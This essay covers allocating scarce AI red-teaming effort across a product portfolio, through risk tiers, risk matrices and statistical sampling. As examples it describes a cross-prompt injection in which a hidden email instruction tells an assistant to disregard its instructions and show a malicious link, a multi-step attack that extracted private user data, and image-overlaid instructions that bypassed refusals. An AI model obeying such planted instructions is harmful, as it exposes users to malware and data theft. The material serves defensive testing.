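# Allocating scarce red-teaming effort across many AI products

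## Why an expert team cannot test every AI product

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker or an unlucky user would, to find harmful failures before others do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations it ran for the US government. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. Microsoft established a red team for AI in 2018, and by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also had dedicated teams, according to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026).

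Expert teams are small central groups of specialists, each responsible for a large portfolio of products. A product here means the whole AI system that users encounter, including the model, its tools, data access and filters, and the users themselves. Many products can run on the same underlying model, called the base model, and still carry very different risks. One language model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another. In an interview with CSO Online, Dane Sherrets of the security testing company HackerOne compared the model to an engine and advised testers to "red team the entire car".

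Benchmarking, one of three practices that overlap with red teaming, runs a fixed set of test inputs through a system and produces a score, which makes systems comparable. It can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own operations, describes work that no existing benchmark could have done. The red team connected a language model to speech software to find out whether the combination could run a telephone scam from end to end. Once a red team has described a new harm of this kind, others can write a benchmark for it.

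Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, is the practice most similar to AI red-teaming. Penetration testers generally assume an intruder and a weakness that either exists or doesn't. AI products can fail without an attacker, and their failures are less clear-cut. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, a customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told CSO Online that the people his staff imitate include "a teenager with a potty mouth" as well as the intelligence services of hostile states. His team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist.

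An auditor checks a system, and usually its paperwork, against criteria set in advance and gives an opinion on whether the system meets them. A red team cannot give such an opinion. If it finds no serious flaw (a clean test), this shows only that these people, using these methods, found none in the time they had.

Majumdar and colleagues think that current red-teaming practice is too narrow. They would involve red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from the first proposal, when they would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, to retirement. There is a good case for this, but it would take more expert time per product, and organisations are short of experts' time.

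### What one operation involves

Microsoft's team calls a single engagement an operation. Bullwinkel and colleagues break each operation down into a system, an actor, a technique, a weakness and an impact. In their example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email, and the actor is a scammer who sends the user an ordinary-looking message. The message contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and show a malicious link. Security researchers call this technique a cross-prompt injection attack, because the attacker's command arrives inside material that the assistant was only supposed to read. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions from the data they are processing. The impact depends on where the link leads, since a user who clicks it might install malware or hand over private data.

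The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Microsoft's testers play both, and the same five headings apply to each.

Testers plan by asking what the product can do and where people will use it, deciding which harms would matter, and then working backwards to the ways someone could cause them. This saves effort by ruling out some attacks early. For example, a small model that cannot decode base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, will not follow a malicious instruction in that encoding, so there is little point in trying one. But the remaining attacks can take many steps. In one operation, the team first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, then injected a command that made the system write a script calling those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user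 data. The testers wrote those prompts by hand, using their understanding of how the parts of that product fitted together.

Having to repeat attacks adds to the work of testing. As Sherrets pointed out, the same attack may work 90 times in 100 or only once in 100, so testers use an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. If the rate is 1 in 100 and attempts are independent, a tester who tries 100 times still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.99 to the power of 100), and would need 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Software can easily repeat a known attack, but working out which attacks are worth repeating is slower.

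### The size of the shortage

Microsoft publishes more about its workload than most companies do. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release from July 2025 to June 2026. It also supported more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which are uses that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These reviews check a release against company policy and so resemble audits. The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in calendar year 2025, up from the 67 that Microsoft had reported for 2024.

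Microsoft's published totals cannot be used to calculate coverage, the share of a defined set that testing has touched, because they do not provide a numerator and denominator from the same set. Dividing 100 by 2,500 therefore does not show that experts test 4 per cent of the company's AI products. The two figures cover periods that share only six months. The reviews count features as well as products, so one product may appear several times, and the sensitive-use cases may overlap with the larger group. One operation can also cover several products. Bullwinkel and colleagues count over 80 operations covering more than 100 products up to October 2024. About 24 per cent of those products were base models, according to the breakdown in SC Media, a security news site, and a flaw in a base model may affect everything that runs on it.

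To cover each of 2,500 releases once, 100 operations would have to take on 25 releases each. Covering only the 450 sensitive uses would still require 4.5 per operation, whereas operations up to 2024 averaged roughly 1.25 products. Duplicate entries and shared base models could account for part of that difference, but hardly all of it. Product teams do their own red teaming on the remaining releases with tools and guidance from the experts, and Microsoft runs automated measurement centrally, but most of these releases probably don't get the specialists' attention.

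Other companies' figures are less complete. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). An exercise at Google may involve a very different amount of work from an operation at Microsoft, and Google describes its application launches only as "many", so there is no way to calculate a ratio of exercises to launches. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* shows the demand for review at a business software company. In its 2026 fiscal year, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 capabilities for customers before deployment.

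Government testers handle far smaller numbers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evaluated over 30 models in about two years from November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has over 100 technical staff, who also do research. Neither body does much of the testing that a company's own team needs to do. Both examine advanced models for dangers to national security and public safety, and developers frequently give the American centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. That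 is a sensible way to learn what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether a particular email assistant, with its filters on and access to a mailbox, will give a scammer the user's data.

Demand is also growing quickly. Organisations' average number of AI agents (systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text) nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026, according to a Salesforce study reported by the trade publication Customer Experience Dive. Creating and activating an agent took under two days on average. Salesforce sells software for building agents and drew the usage data from its own customers, who are likely to be keener on agents than most, so the growth rate may not hold for organisations in general. The build time matters more, because a week of expert testing takes more working time than building an agent that is finished in two days.

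Hiring more testers would help only up to a point, because testers can find some failures only if they know a particular language, region or technical field. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, from July 2026, acknowledges that no single internal team can fully reproduce that knowledge. In response, the company has made gifts to 18 university laboratories and set up a network of outside specialists. Over the preceding year it had also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with deep knowledge of areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These arrangements add capacity, but someone still has to decide which products to use it on.

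### Three decisions and two aims

An expert team with more products than it has time to test must decide which to test, how deeply to test each one, and when to retest. Testing effort is usually measured in expert-weeks, where one expert-week is one week of one expert's testing time.

The depth of testing can matter as much as the choice of product, which people discuss most. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when they overlaid the same kind of instruction on an image. A team that tested only typed requests would have found few failures. Retesting matters too, because a new base model or a new permission can make earlier results out of date. Tom Gillis of Cisco, which sells security products, told CSO Online that the idea of securing a system and then expecting it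 to stay unchanged for 18 months is "permanently dead".

Which products a team should test depends on whether it wants to find flaws for product teams to repair or to learn how safe the whole portfolio is, which a board or regulator is likely to ask. A team looking for flaws should test the products where it expects them, but the failures it finds will be weak evidence about the rest of the portfolio. To assess the whole portfolio, a team has to spend some of its time on products that are probably fine. Microsoft separates adversarial testing by its AI Red Team from systematic measurement, and Google separates unstructured red teaming from its scaled evaluations. Dividing the work this way does not settle how many expert-weeks each aim deserves.

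### An example portfolio

A small invented case makes these trade-offs easier to calculate. One team has 120 expert-weeks a year and 200 products in three classes. Class A might include agents that move money or handle medical records, class B customer-facing chatbots, and class C internal drafting aids. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
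| Number of products | 10 | 40 | 150 | 200 |
| Loss if someone exploits a serious flaw | 100 | 20 | 2 | |
| Chance that a product has such a flaw | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Finding rate *a*, per expert-week | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Expected number of products with a flaw | 5 | 12 | 30 | 47 |
| Expected loss per product before testing | 50 | 6 | 0.4 | |
| Expected loss per class before testing | 500 | 240 | 60 | 800 |

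A product's expected loss is the chance that it has a flaw multiplied by the loss the flaw would cause. Each class A product therefore starts with an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the ten class A products start with a combined expected loss of 500.

Each product has at most one serious flaw. If the flaw exists, *t* expert-weeks of testing find it with probability 1 − exp(−*at*). Under this formula, each further hour of testing is equally likely to find a flaw that is still hidden. For a flawed class A product, the probability of finding the flaw is 0.22 after one week, 0.39 after two and 0.63 after four, so each added week raises it by less than the one before. The finding rate *a* is lowest in class A, on the assumption that products with more tools and data take longer to explore.

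The product team completely repairs any flaw the expert team finds, without using any expert time. If the experts miss a flaw, somebody exploits it during the year. A product's residual risk, the expected loss after testing and repair, is therefore its starting loss multiplied by exp(−*at*). Four weeks of testing reduce the residual risk of one class A product from 50 to 18.4.

The case also assumes that the team knows every number in the table and has put every product in the right class, that a flaw in one product reveals nothing about any other, and that no product changes during the year. None of these assumptions is fully true of real portfolios, and much of the disagreement over allocation is about which ones are wrong enough to matter.

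Even under these generous assumptions, the team cannot test every product thoroughly. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, it needs 9.2 expert-weeks on a class A product, 4.6 on a class B product and 2.3 on a class C product. Covering the whole portfolio would take about 622 expert-weeks, more than five times what the team has. Class C products alone would take 345 expert-weeks, though they account for only 60 of the 800 units of expected loss.

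The two aims call for different choices of products here as well. If the team spends the whole year on class A, it tests a class in which half the products have a serious flaw, compared with 47 in 200, or 23.5 per cent, across the portfolio. Anyone who took the class A result as typical would overstate how common serious flaws are by a factor of about two. A random sample of 20 products would give an unbiased estimate, but on average it would include only one product from class A, which accounts for most of the expected loss.

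There are four main views on how such a team should spend its time. The first is to rank the products by the harm they could do and assign the experts to those at the top. The second is to test a representative sample, so that the organisation also learns something about the products it didn't test. The third is to test every product lightly with automated tools, while people track how much of the portfolio and its risks the tests have covered. The fourth is to spend each additional hour on the product where testing is likely to reveal the most flaws, weighted by harm, and to move the experts when testing another product is likely to reveal more.

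## The first view: rank products by the harm they could do

Microsoft, the European Union, the US government and bank supervisors in several countries all sort AI systems or models into risk tiers according to the harm they could do. An organisation assigns a product to a tier before testing it, and the tier determines how much scrutiny the product gets, with the highest tier getting the most.

The main argument for tiers is that a few products account for most of the severe harm. A drafting aid that writes a bad paragraph wastes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas an agent with authority to pay invoices can lose a great deal of money in one run. In the example portfolio, the ten class A products are 5 per cent of the total but account for 500 of the 800 units of expected loss. If a team ranks the most harmful products correctly, it can tolerate a poor ranking of the rest.

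Assigning tiers also takes little work. A product team already knows whether its product sends email, reads medical records or serves the public, so nobody has to attack the product to find out. If a specialist spent an hour checking the answers for each of the 200 products, that would take 200 hours, about 4 per cent of the expert team's year.

A team can also explain its choice to outsiders. After an incident, a board or regulator will want to know why the experts tested one product and not another. If the reason is that only one handled medical records, a non-specialist can check it. A tester's hunch is much harder to defend, even when it is a good one. All of this assumes that facts known before testing predict where the serious flaws are.

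### How Microsoft routes a product

Microsoft rewrote its internal rulebook for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, in the year to June 2026. The procedure begins with an inventory in which staff classify each technology as a model, a platform service that others build on, or an application. They then identify which of the technology's capabilities or uses need extra assessment.

The employee preparing a release next answers a few factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and direct the employee to the matching requirements. Some requirements apply to every product of a given type, and others apply only in particular cases, such as agents or products that hold open-ended personal conversations. People with no training in risk can use this system, because two people who know a product should agree on whether it can send email, even if they disagree about whether it is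 dangerous. Microsoft has also added quality checks on the routing, which is sensible because the person answering may want a lighter review.

Some releases also need a sensitive-use review, which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI oversees. A product needs one if a foreseeable use or misuse would meet any of three criteria, which cover legal status and life chances, serious injury, and human rights. Microsoft's examples are a system that prioritises access to healthcare, a safety alert system in an industrial workplace, and computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right of assembly. The company has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of which arrived between July 2025 and June 2026.

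The risk level also determines who red-teams a product. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under a voluntary international scheme, the company's AI Red Team manually tests the models and products that Microsoft has designated high risk. This team is independent of the product teams. For everything else, the developers generally do the manual red teaming themselves, and reviewers consider the results when deciding whether the product is ready to launch. Both the AI Red Team and the developers also use automated tools, including PyRIT, which expands on a tester's initial prompts and scores the answers.

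Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent that can send emails and manage calendars inside a company's Microsoft 365 account. It went to sensitive-use review because of its agentic capabilities. The reviewers and the AI Red Team together identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in material the agent reads. Cowork's developers then ran custom evaluations of those risks and added safeguards. For instance, the user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original request already gave permission.

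In Microsoft's account of the case, the experts help decide what to look for, and the developers do much of the measuring. That may be the only workable arrangement, since the experts run too few operations to dedicate one to every sensitive use. Somebody still has to choose among the highest-ranked products, and the three criteria don't help with that.

### Why the ranking starts from harm

Microsoft's testers choose their targets within a product in much the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible impacts because this makes an operation more likely to produce findings that matter outside the laboratory. A team that starts from a favourite attack may get it to work without finding anything that would hurt anyone. An organisation can rank a whole portfolio by what each system can do and where people use it, as testers do when they plan an operation.

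Greater capability can make a product both more harmful and easier to attack. A larger model generally contains more knowledge of subjects such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, so it can give more help to someone who wants to misuse it. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 family of language models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions. This makes them more useful, but may also make them more likely to follow malicious instructions.

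A model's capability alone would be a poor basis for assigning products to tiers, because even an old, weak model can do serious harm in a hospital. An organisation that ranked its products by the model inside them would rank some of the most dangerous ones too low.

A team can only rank products by the harms it thinks of, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that harms are often difficult to anticipate. An airline ranking its products in advance would probably have listed rude or unhelpful answers among the dangers of a customer service chatbot, but might well have missed the invented refund policy that led a customer to sue Air Canada.

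### What regulators put in the top tier

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its purpose. It lists eight areas, including employment, education, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement and border control. It also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider of a listed system can argue that the system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

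Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance before putting them on the market, and must make them resistant to attack. For most of the listed uses, providers check their own compliance. Only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models are explicitly required to do adversarial testing, so a high-risk label does not by itself require red-teaming. The duties for high-risk systems have also not taken effect yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

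The US government's rules for its own use of AI depend on how much weight officials give to a system's output. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Letting AI decide which benefit claims to reject would meet this definition, but using it to tidy the wording of the rejection letters probably would not.

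Before using a high-impact system, agencies must test it in a way that reflects what they expect to happen in the real world. If they cannot see a vendor's model or code, they can query the service and observe its answers. They must also write an impact assessment and keep monitoring the system. The budget office gave them a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless it had a waiver.

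Bank supervisors were sorting models into tiers before chatbots were common. These models are usually statistical tools, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced the main American guidance, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks now judge a model's materiality by its exposure, meaning how much their business decisions depend on its output, and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. More material models warrant more rigorous testing and oversight. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to record that it exists and watch for changes that would make it material.

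The new guidance gives little direct help to a team with a portfolio of chatbots and agents. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from it because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information about banks' use of these systems.

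Other documents have begun to fill the gap. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers agents under the heading "Super Intelligence" and offers bank examiners an illustrative method for assigning risk tiers. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published tiers in September that examiners may use.

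Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has included AI in its general rules for models. Under its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on May 1, 2027, financial institutions will rate each model on factors that include its potential financial impact, its effect on customers and its level of autonomy. The rating determines how often, how intensively and how broadly reviewers examine the model. OSFI bases the rating on inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. Red teams could usefully copy this rule so that a product can't leave the top tier because of a filter that nobody has attacked.

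Since May 17, 2024, British banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital have had to sort their models into tiers. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), they rate each model for materiality and complexity, and its tier determines how rigorously and how often they validate it. The regulator's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended the principles in April 2026 only to clarify them, so the tiering rules still apply.

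Under the British rules, each time a bank validates a model, someone independent must reassess its tier and the information behind it. This is a good way to catch models in the wrong tier, but banks validate low-tier models less often, so the models that most need to move up may wait longest to be reassessed.

### Three ways to calculate a tier

An organisation can combine its answers into a tier in several ways. With an additive score, assessors give points for each risk factor and add them up. With a risk matrix, they rate likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and use the two ratings, or their product, to find the tier. With a trigger rule, a single "yes" on a list of serious conditions puts the product in the top tier. Microsoft's sensitive-use criteria are a trigger rule, and the EU's list of high-risk uses is close to one.

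The choice of method can change the answer. Suppose a company gives 50 employees an agent that reads their mailboxes and can send, move and delete messages without asking. The scores and cut-offs below are invented.

| Method | Scores for the email agent | Cut-offs | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | Sensitive data 4, power to act 4, number of users 1, effect on rights 0, physical danger 0; total 9 out of 20 | Top from 14, middle from 8 | Middle |
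| Risk matrix | Likelihood 2 × impact 3 = 6 out of 25 | Top from 15, middle from 8 | Bottom |
| Trigger rule | Acts without approval: yes | Top if any answer is "yes" | Top |

In an additive score, a low mark on one factor can cancel a high mark on another. The agent gets the maximum for sensitive data and for power to act, but ranks in the middle because it has few users and cannot injure anyone. Adding the marks also counts access to private mail and the ability to send messages separately, although they are much worse together. An attacker who hides an instruction in an incoming message can use the agent to read the mail and then send it out.

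The matrix result depends heavily on the likelihood rating. An assessor might enter 2 because the company has had no such incident. A red teamer who knows how often email assistants obey hidden instructions might enter 5, which would raise the score from 6 to 15 and move the agent from the bottom tier to the top. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) advise red teams to put numbers on both the value of an AI system's assets and their likelihood of exploitation before an engagement. The value is usually easier to estimate. For a new product, the best evidence about likelihood comes from the testing that the estimate is meant to help allocate.

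A trigger rule avoids both problems, but the top tier can grow too large. More than 30 per cent of Microsoft's recent sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar autonomy. If 60 of the 200 products in the example portfolio could act without approval, splitting the 120 expert-weeks equally among them would give each one two weeks. If a class A product has a serious flaw, two weeks of testing have a 39 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 95 per cent for 12 weeks. A team using triggers therefore needs another way to rank the products that meet them.

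Official schemes would also differ on the email agent. The EU's high-risk list does not cover it in ordinary office use, but probably would if a company used it to screen job applications. A US agency would have to call it high-impact only if its output became a principal basis for a consequential decision. Its autonomy would count towards a higher rating under the Canadian guideline, and Microsoft sent a similar product for sensitive-use review. Schemes based on consequential decisions can miss a product whose main danger is that an attacker might take control of it.

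### Cox's case against risk matrices

The best-known criticism of the matrix is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), in which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance would.

His argument is easiest to follow with two levels on each axis. Suppose a likelihood above 0.5 counts as high, and so does a loss above 50 on a 100-point scale. Products high on both go in the top tier, products high on one go in the middle, and the rest go at the bottom. A product with a likelihood of 0.4 and a loss of 35 lands at the bottom, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 35 = 14. A product with a likelihood of 0.6 and a loss of 15 lands in the middle, although its expected loss is only 0.6 × 15 = 9.

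This reversal can affect a whole portfolio. Suppose that each product's likelihood of failure and its loss, expressed as a fraction of 100, add up to 0.75, so that likelier failures are always milder. No product can then be high on both. Every product with the bottom rating has an expected loss above 12.5, while every product with the middle rating has one below 12.5. The matrix would therefore be wrong every time it rated one product above another, whereas tossing a coin to decide which was riskier would be right half the time.

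In an AI portfolio, the products most likely to fail may well be the ones whose failures do the least harm. A company may tolerate frequent failures in a chatbot because each one does little harm, and put most of its engineering effort into an agent that moves money.

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often share a box. In a matrix with two levels on each axis and hazards spread evenly across it, the only comparisons certain to be right are those between the highest-risk and lowest-risk boxes, which make up one in eight random pairs. A matrix also omits how much a week of work would reduce each risk, so it cannot show how to divide a budget.

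Defenders of matrices, such as the security risk consultant Julian Talbot, reply that matrices are practical tools for comparing and discussing risks when good data do not exist. On this view, people use a matrix to sort a long list roughly and then apply judgement, and should not expect it to produce an optimal budget. Defenders can also point out that Cox's worst case does not arise when the likelier failures are also the more harmful ones, because a matrix then puts products in roughly the right order.

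The reply works for the example portfolio, where both the chance of a flaw and the loss it would cause rise from class C to class A. It works less well as a general defence, because a team usually doesn't know which pattern its portfolio follows. The mistakes can also be large. In Cox's case, a product with a likelihood of 0.74 and a loss of 1 has an expected loss of 0.74, yet it ranks above the product with an expected loss of 14. A team that has numerical estimates should multiply them instead of using a matrix. A team with only rough impressions can still use a matrix to separate obvious extremes, but should not rely on it for close decisions.

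### What ranking achieves in the example portfolio

The strictest way to follow the ranking is to spend all 120 expert-weeks on class A, which gives each of its ten products 12 weeks. At a finding rate of 0.25 per week, exp(−0.25 × 12), or about 5 per cent, of the expected loss remains, so class A's expected loss falls from 500 units to about 25. The team removes about 475 of the portfolio's 800 units without looking at the other 190 products.

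An equal split gives every product 0.6 weeks, or three working days. It removes about 70 units of expected loss from class A, 62 from class B and 27 from class C, for a total of 159. Ranking removes three times as much with the same staff.

Managers who judged the experts by the number of flaws they reported would see the equal split as more than three times as productive as staying in class A, even though it is the less useful plan. The equal split finds about 17 serious flaws on average, but more than 13 of them are in class C, where flaws are plentiful and easy to find but do little damage. The team that stays in class A finds fewer than five.

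Ranking can beat an equal split even when the harm estimates are imprecise. In the table, an exploited flaw in class A does 100 units of harm. The equal split would do as well only if that figure fell to about 22, barely above the 20 for class B. The team could overestimate the harm in its top tier by a factor of four and still be right to concentrate its effort there, provided it had put the right products in that tier.

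Concentrating on class A is still wasteful by the end of the year. The twelfth week on a class A product removes about 0.7 units of expected loss, whereas the first week on any class B product would remove about 2.4. All 300 units of expected loss in classes B and C also remain, and the experts have learned nothing about whether their estimates for those 190 products were right.

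## The second view: test a sample that speaks for the whole portfolio

A team that spends the whole year testing class A cannot find out that a class C product belongs in class A. It finds serious flaws only in class A because it tests nothing else, so its records seem to confirm the ranking it started with. Suppose five of the 150 class C products carry class A's risk. They add 5 × 50 = 250 units of expected loss, over four times the 60 units in the table for all of class C, and the team sees no sign of them until one causes an incident.

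When the team picks products at random, nobody's expectations influence which ones it tests. Each product has a known chance of selection, so the team can use the sample to estimate results for the whole portfolio, including products it didn't test, and calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be. A manager who picks 20 products that look typical can't calculate this, even if the picks are sensible.

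The claim covers only products on the list the team samples from. If a sales department built an agent last week and told nobody, that agent cannot be selected.

### Ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every set of *n* products from a portfolio of *N* is equally likely. The share of flawed products in the sample estimates the share in the portfolio. If the true share is *p*, the estimate's standard error, which is its typical distance from the truth, is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)]. For 20 products from the example portfolio, where *p* is 23.5 per cent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The estimate would usually fall between 6 and 41 per cent, too wide a range to help a board much. These figures assume that testing identifies every flawed product in the sample. If it identifies nine in ten, the estimate will be a tenth too low on average.

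A stratified sample does better by using what the team already knows. The team divides the portfolio into groups, samples each separately, and weights each group's average by the number of products in it. Neyman allocation sets the sample size for each group *h* at *n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ*N*ₖ*S*ₖ, where *N*ₕ is the number of products in the group, *S*ₕ is their standard deviation (how much they differ), and the sum is over all groups. Large or varied groups get more of the sample. If all the products in a group were identical, testing one would be enough.

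Suppose the team wants to estimate the portfolio's total loss. A class A product loses either 100 or nothing, so its standard deviation is 50, compared with 9.2 in class B and 0.8 in class C. Multiplying by the class sizes gives 500, 367 and 120. If the sample is split in proportion to these figures, class A gets about half of it despite having 5 per cent of the products. Class A products also take longer to test, and the usual correction divides each figure by the square root of the time one test takes. If each test is long enough to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the year's 120 expert-weeks cover eight products from class A, eight from class B and four from class C. The standard error is about 155 units on a total of 800. A simple random sample using the same expert time would cover about 39 products and have a standard error of about 465.

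This plan also removes about 405 units of expected loss, close to the 475 the team would remove by testing only class A. The two aims conflict less when the team wants to estimate the total loss than when it wants to estimate how common flaws are. But the allocation depends on the team's guess about how much the products in each class vary. If five dangerous products had been placed in class C by mistake, the true standard deviation there would be about 13, and the formula would assign most of the sample to that class. A team that trusts its tiers will draw only four products from it.

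Auditors often want every dollar, rather than every invoice, to have the same chance of selection. Monetary-unit sampling does this, so a $100,000 invoice is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. The chance that an item enters a sample of *n* is *n* × *x*/*X*, where *x* is the item's value and *X* is the total value. For AI products, *x* could be the loss from an exploited flaw. The example portfolio has a total exposure of 10 × 100 + 40 × 20 + 150 × 2 = 2,100 units. In a sample of 18, each class A product has an 86 per cent chance of selection and each class C product less than 2 per cent. Each flawed product in the sample then adds about 117 units (2,100/18) to the estimate of total loss.

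This method suits a portfolio whose exposures vary smoothly, because nobody has to decide where one class ends and the next begins. In auditing, it is known to be weak at catching understated amounts. A $1 million debt recorded as $1 will almost never be sampled. A misplaced product, one in a lower risk tier than its real risk warrants, is understated in the same way.

Acceptance sampling comes from factories, where an inspector tests *n* items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most *c* are defective. If a batch of *N* items has *D* defects, the chance of acceptance is the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of C(*D*, *k*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A team could treat class C as the batch and a misplaced product as a defect, and recheck the whole class if the sample contains one.

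If five of the 150 class C products are misplaced, a random draw of 30 has a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A draw of 15 has a 41 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the team would have to draw 67 products, nearly half the class. Random draws are good at revealing that a tiering system is badly wrong, but they can easily miss a few mistakes.

Sequential testing saves effort because the team can stop once it has enough evidence. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the team chooses an acceptable rate of misplaced products, *p*₀, and an alarming rate, *p*₁, and keeps a running score. Each misplaced product adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) to the score, and each correctly placed one adds ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], which is negative. The team raises the alarm when the score reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] and accepts the class when it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)]. Here α and β are the tolerated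 risks of a false alarm and a missed one.

Suppose the team would accept 2 per cent of products being misplaced, would be alarmed by 10 per cent, and tolerates a 5 per cent risk each of a false alarm and a missed problem. If it treats the draws as independent, it can accept the class after 35 products if all of them are correctly placed. It can raise an alarm if two of the first five products are misplaced, or three of the first 25. A plan with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs 89 products.

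### What a clean sample shows

If a sample contains no misplaced products, the team still needs to know how many could remain. If the true rate is *p* and the team makes *n* independent draws, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications so far, and recommends it for samples above 30.

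If the team draws 30 of the 150 class C products at random and finds none misplaced, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10 per cent, which is 15 products. The exact bound is lower because the class is finite and the team has already cleared a fifth of it. If 12 of the 150 products were misplaced, a draw of 30 would have a 6 per cent chance of including none of them. With 13, the chance falls below 5 per cent, so the exact bound is 12 products. This bound holds even if many of the products share a base model, because the randomness comes from how the team picks the sample.

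Twelve is the largest number reasonably consistent with the evidence, and the likely number may be far smaller. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this pessimism, which compounds beyond the stated 5 per cent when several bounds are combined. If a team added up separate upper bounds for classes A, B and C, the total would be too pessimistic to use for planning.

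### Prompts are not products

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts on one product, with *n* as the number of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. A product that received 10,000 such prompts a day could still produce 57 harmful outputs a day. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a tester needs nearly 3,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing any harmful output.

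Counting prompts instead of products can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the team draws 30 class C products, sends each one 100 prompts and sees no failures. The team has still examined only 30 products, so up to 12 class C products could be misplaced. Dividing three by the 3,000 prompts gives 0.1 per cent, but that figure is not a bound on the share of misplaced products.

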